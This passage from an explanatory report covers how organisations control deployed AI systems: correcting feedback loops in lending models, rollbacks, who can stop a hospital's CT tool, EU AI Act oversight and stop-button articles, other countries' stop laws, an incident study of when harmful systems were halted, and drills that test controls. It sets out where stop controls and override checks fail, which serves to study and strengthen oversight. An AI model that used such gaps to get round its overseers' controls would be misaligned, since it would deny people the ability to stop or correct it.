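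Randomly refusing people who qualify is harder to justify, because it denies them something they would otherwise have received, and the lender can already see whether approved customers repay. Random decisions are also unsuitable where one mistake could be fatal. A hospital shouldn't withhold a treatment it knows works just to improve its training data, although it can randomise between options when doctors don't know which is better. In either case, people outside the team that wants the data should approve the plan.

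Exploration doesn't have to be purely random. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares firms' existing choices of interviewees with those of an ordinary machine-learning model and of a model designed to explore. The researchers had only past records, so, like the firms, they couldn't see how candidates who weren't interviewed would have done.

### Recording probabilities and reweighting

Random decisions are much more useful if the lender records the probability of each one. Suppose 100,000 people apply. The lender approves all 60,000 with low scores for risk, of whom 4% default, and a random 2% of the other 40,000, of whom 25% default. Its records contain 60,800 loans and 2,600 defaults, a rate of 4.3%. To estimate the rate for all applicants, it gives each loan a weight of 1 divided by its probability of approval. The 800 randomly approved loans each count 50 times:

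(2,400 + 50 × 200) / (60,000 + 50 × 800) = 12.4%

This is the true rate for the whole group. Dropping police records works on the same principle as reweighting, but it discards cases from the districts police visit most instead of giving them less weight.

Storing one more number per decision adds almost no overhead, but the estimates are noisy. The 200 defaults could easily be 24 higher or lower by chance, which would move the estimate by 1.2 percentage points. If the lender approved only 0.1% of the riskier group, each loan would count 1,000 times and a few defaults could dominate the result. If it approved none, it would have no repayment data from that group to reweight.

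The recorded probability also has to be right. If loan officers override some of the random approvals, the true probability is below 2% and may depend on something the officers saw but didn't record. When engineers train on overridden cases, they should use whether the loan was repaid as the label, where that is known. If they use the officers' decisions instead, the model will learn to imitate those decisions, including the mistakes.

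Lenders that make no decisions at random can sometimes use differences between their loan officers instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes comparing similar applicants who went to different officers, since a stricter officer refuses people whom a more lenient one would approve. This works only if applicants are assigned to officers almost at random. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a plausible range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and train the model for the worst case within it. In their lending simulation, the results came close to those of retraining with every applicant's outcome. The worst-case guarantee is weaker when the lender knows little about the people it refuses, because the range then has to be wide.

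### Tagging and excluding records

Engineers can also tag each record that a model influenced with that model's version, and exclude the tagged records from training if enough others remain. The lineage records described earlier can hold these tags. A video site might tag each click with the video's position on the page, then train only on clicks from pages where it shuffled the videos.

The lender cannot practically exclude the records its model influenced, because they include every loan made since the model was introduced. It would have to train on older loans, which may be a poor guide to current customers. It should keep the tags and reweight the records instead.

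With text from the web, it is hard to know what to tag. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists identifying synthetic content among ways to reduce model collapse, but detectors make mistakes. Suppose a quarter of pages contain AI-generated text, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of human pages. After filtering, 3.4% of the remaining pages still contain AI text, more than three times the 1% that can be harmful in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis. The developer also loses one human page in 20. If the detector tends to flag unusual writing, the filter will remove some of the rare text it was meant to protect.

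### What an old model can't restore

Rolling back a model may not undo a feedback loop, because people keep the memories, debts and habits they acquired while the model was in use. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, in which case a rollback would undo the loop.

An experiment on the social network X suggests that turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who had used the algorithmic feed, turning it off had no comparable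 effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. The two results come from different groups of users, but they fit the explanation that the algorithm's early effects persisted.

The lender can run into the same problem after a rollback. Under version 11, it refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, an estimate based only on debt as a share of annual income. Suppose that under a faulty version 12, the lender refuses a customer it would have approved under version 11. She borrows from a more expensive company instead, and her debt rises from 35% to 45% of her income.

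| Time | Model in service | Her debt | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | Version 11 | 35% | 9.5% | Approved |
| During the fault | Version 12 | 35% | Wrong | Refused |
| After the rollback | Version 11 | 45% | 14.8% | Refused |

The lender has restored the weights, features and cut-off exactly, but the customer still can't get a loan. If she pays off one percentage point a month, she will qualify again after nine months. Until then the lender collects no repayment record from her, so the fault also affects the data for version 13. Scoring her on her old debt of 35% would get her approved but understate the risk, because she does owe the extra money.

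## Who can use each control, and how controls are tested

The lender in these examples built its own model, so its staff can use almost every control. Many organisations buy a model from another company and can use only some of the controls.

One example is the hospital that bought a new scanner, after which its AI tool for head CT scans began mistaking calcium deposits for bleeding. Suppose the tool runs on servers that its supplier rents from a cloud company. Radiologists can override its findings, and the hospital can stop sending it scans from the new machine or switch it off. A lasting repair probably requires retraining the model on scans from that machine, which only the supplier can do because it has the weights and the training data. If an update from the supplier had caused the fault, the hospital couldn't roll it back either, because the supplier keeps the earlier versions in its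 own registry.

| Control operation | Who can carry it out | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Block, quarantine or withdraw training data | Supplier | The hospital can stop sharing scans; a regulator or court can order deletion |
| Pause, rewind or repeat training | Supplier | The hospital can report faults and provide scans |
| Refuse promotion | Supplier | The hospital, if its contract lets it decline updates; a regulator, if the change needs approval |
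| Roll back | Supplier | The hospital, if its contract gives it access to earlier versions |
| Limit or divert traffic | Hospital, for its own scans; supplier, for all customers | The cloud company can limit the supplier's computing capacity |
| Disable the endpoint | Supplier or cloud company | A regulator or court can order it |
| Disregard or override an output | Radiologist | The hospital sets the rules and the time available |
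| Reverse a decision | Doctors, if the treatment allows it | A court can award compensation for what doctors can't undo |
| Stop the system | Hospital, for its own use; supplier, for everyone | A regulator or court can order it |
| Retrain after degradation | Supplier | The hospital can provide corrected reports |
| Break a feedback loop | Supplier, with the hospital's records | The hospital can keep some scans away from the tool |

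The supplier may also have good reasons not to do what the hospital wants. If only one of its 200 customers has the new scanner, a change that helps that hospital could make the tool worse for the other 199. The supplier can avoid this by running different versions for different customers, but that costs money, so the hospital should negotiate for it before signing. The hospital could also ask for notice of every update, 90 days' access to the previous version, and a deadline for responding to urgent faults.

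Regulation can slow the repair. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the change first. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. If the CT tool's plan covers retraining for new scanners, the supplier can start retraining at once and release the updated tool when it passes the agreed tests. If the plan covers only two named scanners and the hospital bought a third, the supplier may have to apply again.

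More companies share control of an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone can halt an agent and who typically controls each. The model's developer controls the model and the servers it runs on. The deploying organisation controls the agent's connections to its tools, and either it or a cloud company controls the server that runs the agent's program. A data centre or utility controls the power. Chip makers and regulators can restrict who gets the chips, but export controls don't let anyone switch off chips already in use.

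### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act assigns duties to a system's provider, which develops it or puts it on the market, and to its deployer, which uses it. The CT tool's supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build in controls for overseers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two main points. Under paragraph 4(d), an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under paragraph 4(e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

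Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority, monitor the system and keep the logs they control. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system violates the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it. A recall can include taking a system out of service at customers' sites.

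These provisions let the hospital stop using the tool but don't entitle it to an earlier version or a retrained one. The supplier chooses how to correct the fault. Meanwhile, radiologists may have to work without a tool they have come to rely on.

National authorities can also order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. They can't use the stop button themselves. Their powers suit a persistent fault better than a sudden one, because the lender's income fault would produce about 180,000 harmful outputs in the three weeks the deadline can allow. The European Commission can demand that providers restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose models on which many systems depend. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

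Articles 14, 20 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

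Even then, the rules will apply to most systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that launches its model in November 2027 may never have to add a stop button if it doesn't change the design significantly. The amended article doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

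The stop-button requirement also doesn't cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The lender's credit model is clearly high-risk, but its debt-collection agent may not be, even though it can take money from people's accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents make it harder for a deployer to get the information it needs from the companies that built the model and the system around it.

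### Rules in other countries

Few other laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's new AI law. The other four restrict a service or its use. The table shows four of the seven.

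| Law | Who can act | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent physical harm; the company must comply unless it has good cause not to |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies can also require suspension or recall |
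| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | Provider and regulators | The provider must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat; regulators can order a stop if it refuses to correct violations |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider | Revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

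Korea's law provides the most direct emergency power, but no dedicated organisation exists to use it. An agency would first have to learn about the danger, then find someone at the company who can shut down the right system.

Other guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (MANAGE 2.4) recommends that an organisation have working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, and make clear who is responsible for using them. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) recommends circuit breakers and "one-click" controls so that people can intervene in an emergency.

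The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. The government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export-control measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, block a pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents. The bill doesn't cover chips or the power supply, or specify the sequence of the measures.

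### Who has stopped harmful systems

Perez also examined how often anyone had stopped a harmful AI system in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 from reports. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

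In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre in 2016 and then continued its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

In the remaining 241 incidents, someone or something did interrupt the system.

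| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 | 13% |

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist posts. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

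The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and deepfakes are more likely to attract attention than a less visible error in a company's software. If a technical cutoff stops a system before it hurts anyone, there may be nothing to report, so the low number of cutoffs in the database doesn't show that they work badly. The 80% figure also doesn't mean that people fail to stop four out of five malfunctioning systems.

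### What was missing

Perez found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without one. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. Of the other 632, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Lacked authority | Lacked technology | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
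| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems acting as agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row overlaps with the rows above it. "Lacked authority" often means a company could have switched off its own system but nobody outside the company could make it do so. In the United States, judges used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, for years after critics documented racial disparities in its scores. Turning it off would have been technically easy, but no court or agency did so.

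The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agents, where engineers usually hadn't built a way to stop the system in time. A law giving someone the authority to stop these systems would have helped little without better technology. The agent figures come from only 35 incidents, and about half of those in the technology column involved vehicles. Of the 51 physical harms that lacked a technical stop, 18 came from chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, so those 18 are weak evidence about physical machines.

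The two language models often disagreed. They made the same choice in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the incident, 80% on what stopped it, and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, with a κ of 0.46. These figures imply that about 63% agreement would be expected by chance, because most incidents belonged in the "no stop" category. For feasibility, κ was lower, at 0.32. Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had set in advance and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mainly because they were hard or important, and changed five.

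The finding about authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he reasoned that victims mainly lacked a cross-border right to have the content removed. But he also noted that no technology could reliably screen out such content beforehand, so one could equally call the gap technical.

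Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. If they were excluded, it would be 67%. The models might have classified some of these cases as legal gaps even without the rule, so 41% may be too low. Still, the evidence for a shortage of legal authority is much stronger for economic harm than for deepfakes.

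### Verification and validation

An organisation can test whether its own controls work. ISO/IEC TS 8200 has a clause on this, which separates verification from validation. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need it to do. Suppose the lender specifies that its off switch must reach every server within five minutes. A switch that takes four minutes passes verification, but it fails validation if the on-call engineer can't find it when it's needed.

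TS 8200 includes both functional and non-functional tests. In a functional test, the lender could check that each switch works as labeled and that the dashboard then shows the system's true state. In a non-functional test, it could measure how fast the switch works and check whether it still works when the servers are overloaded and whether people without permission can use it.

The specification also includes retrospective validation, drug manufacturers' term for judging an established process from its past records. The lender could similarly review last year's incidents to see which controls staff tried and whether they worked.

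No organisation can test every control under all conditions. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, which summarises an ISO/IEC guide, recommends using risk to decide what to test first. The lender should test the stop button on an agent that debits bank accounts before the stop button on one that drafts marketing e-mails.

### Running a drill

A drill tests people as well as software. Staff face a realistic fault and have to notice it, decide what to do and use the control.

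Testers can try things on a copy of the system that would be too dangerous on the live one, such as shutting down the collection agent halfway through a debit. But the copy may have different permissions, less traffic and no connection to the real bank. A drill on the live system avoids these differences but could harm customers. Testers can reduce that risk by using invented applicants, choosing a quiet hour and putting one person in charge of calling off the drill if something goes wrong.

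The drill should measure the four time intervals in the exposure formula separately, because each has a different remedy. Suppose the lender's testers recreate the fault in which a supplier sends annual incomes in the monthly field. They first write down the pass criteria, then send invented applications through the live system, marked so that no money leaves the lender. Staff are supposed to divert that supplier's applications to the fixed rule.

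| Check | Pass criterion | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | At most 15 minutes | 14 minutes (9:00 to 9:14) | Yes |
| Time to decide | At most 10 minutes | 17 minutes (9:14 to 9:31) | No |
| Time to act | At most 5 minutes | 2 minutes (9:31 to 9:33) | Yes |
| Time to take effect | At most 5 minutes | 8 minutes (9:33 to 9:41) | No |
| Harmful outputs if the fault were real | At most 210 | 246 | No |
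| Span of control | No other supplier's applications diverted | None diverted | Yes |
| Safe state | No faulty approvals after the control takes effect | 3 approvals from stored scores | No |
| Return to normal | At most 30 minutes after the order | 22 minutes | Yes |

The original fault caused six harmful outputs a minute, so it would have caused 246 in 41 minutes. The record should also name the people involved, the model's version and the cause of each failure. In this drill, the analyst spent most of the 17 minutes trying to reach a manager whose approval she needed. The lender could let analysts divert a single supplier without approval, since a mistaken diversion does little harm. Engineers could then find out why one server took eight minutes to read the new setting, delete the supplier's stored scores as part of the procedure, and repeat the drill.

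A few successful drills don't prove that a control is reliable. A control that fails 26% of the time has a 5% chance of passing ten independent drills in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 drills with no failures, by the same calculation as for rare faults in a canary release. The lender can't assemble its staff that often, but it can have software test the switch every night and keep full drills for the parts that depend on people.

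Some drills should come without warning, because staff who know the date will watch the dashboard more closely, and the managers whose approval they need will answer the phone. The hospital should also include its supplier, for example by calling the emergency number on a Sunday and asking for the previous version, and it should practise working without the tool. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients, during an AI interruption.

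### Controls that exist only on paper

Bauer points out that an outsider can't see whether a person is really able to override a system. An inspector can see that the hospital has appointed and trained an overseer, but that is poor evidence that she would notice a mistake and correct it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiments on automation bias support the point.

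An override log with too few corrections can reveal a problem. Suppose the hospital's tool reads 10,000 scans a year and is wrong about 5% of them. If radiologists catch 60% of the errors, the log should contain about 300 corrections. If it contains only four, either the tool is much better than the hospital thinks, or the radiologists have stopped checking, or they correct reports without recording it. The hospital can find out which by having other experts reread a random sample of scans.

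The hospital can also plant known errors. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. If the hospital adds wrong findings to 50 practice scans and the radiologists catch 30, it can estimate their detection rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The scans must not belong to patients waiting for treatment, and they should look like ordinary work, because people check more carefully when they know they're being tested.

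Documents can also expose a weak control. A rollback plan may name a version that somebody has since deleted, or the person responsible for the off switch may have changed jobs. A contract may promise help with urgent faults without saying how soon. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard asks developers to describe how they will roll a system back and turn features off, and how long each takes to reach every endpoint. An inspector who is given these times should ask when somebody last measured them.
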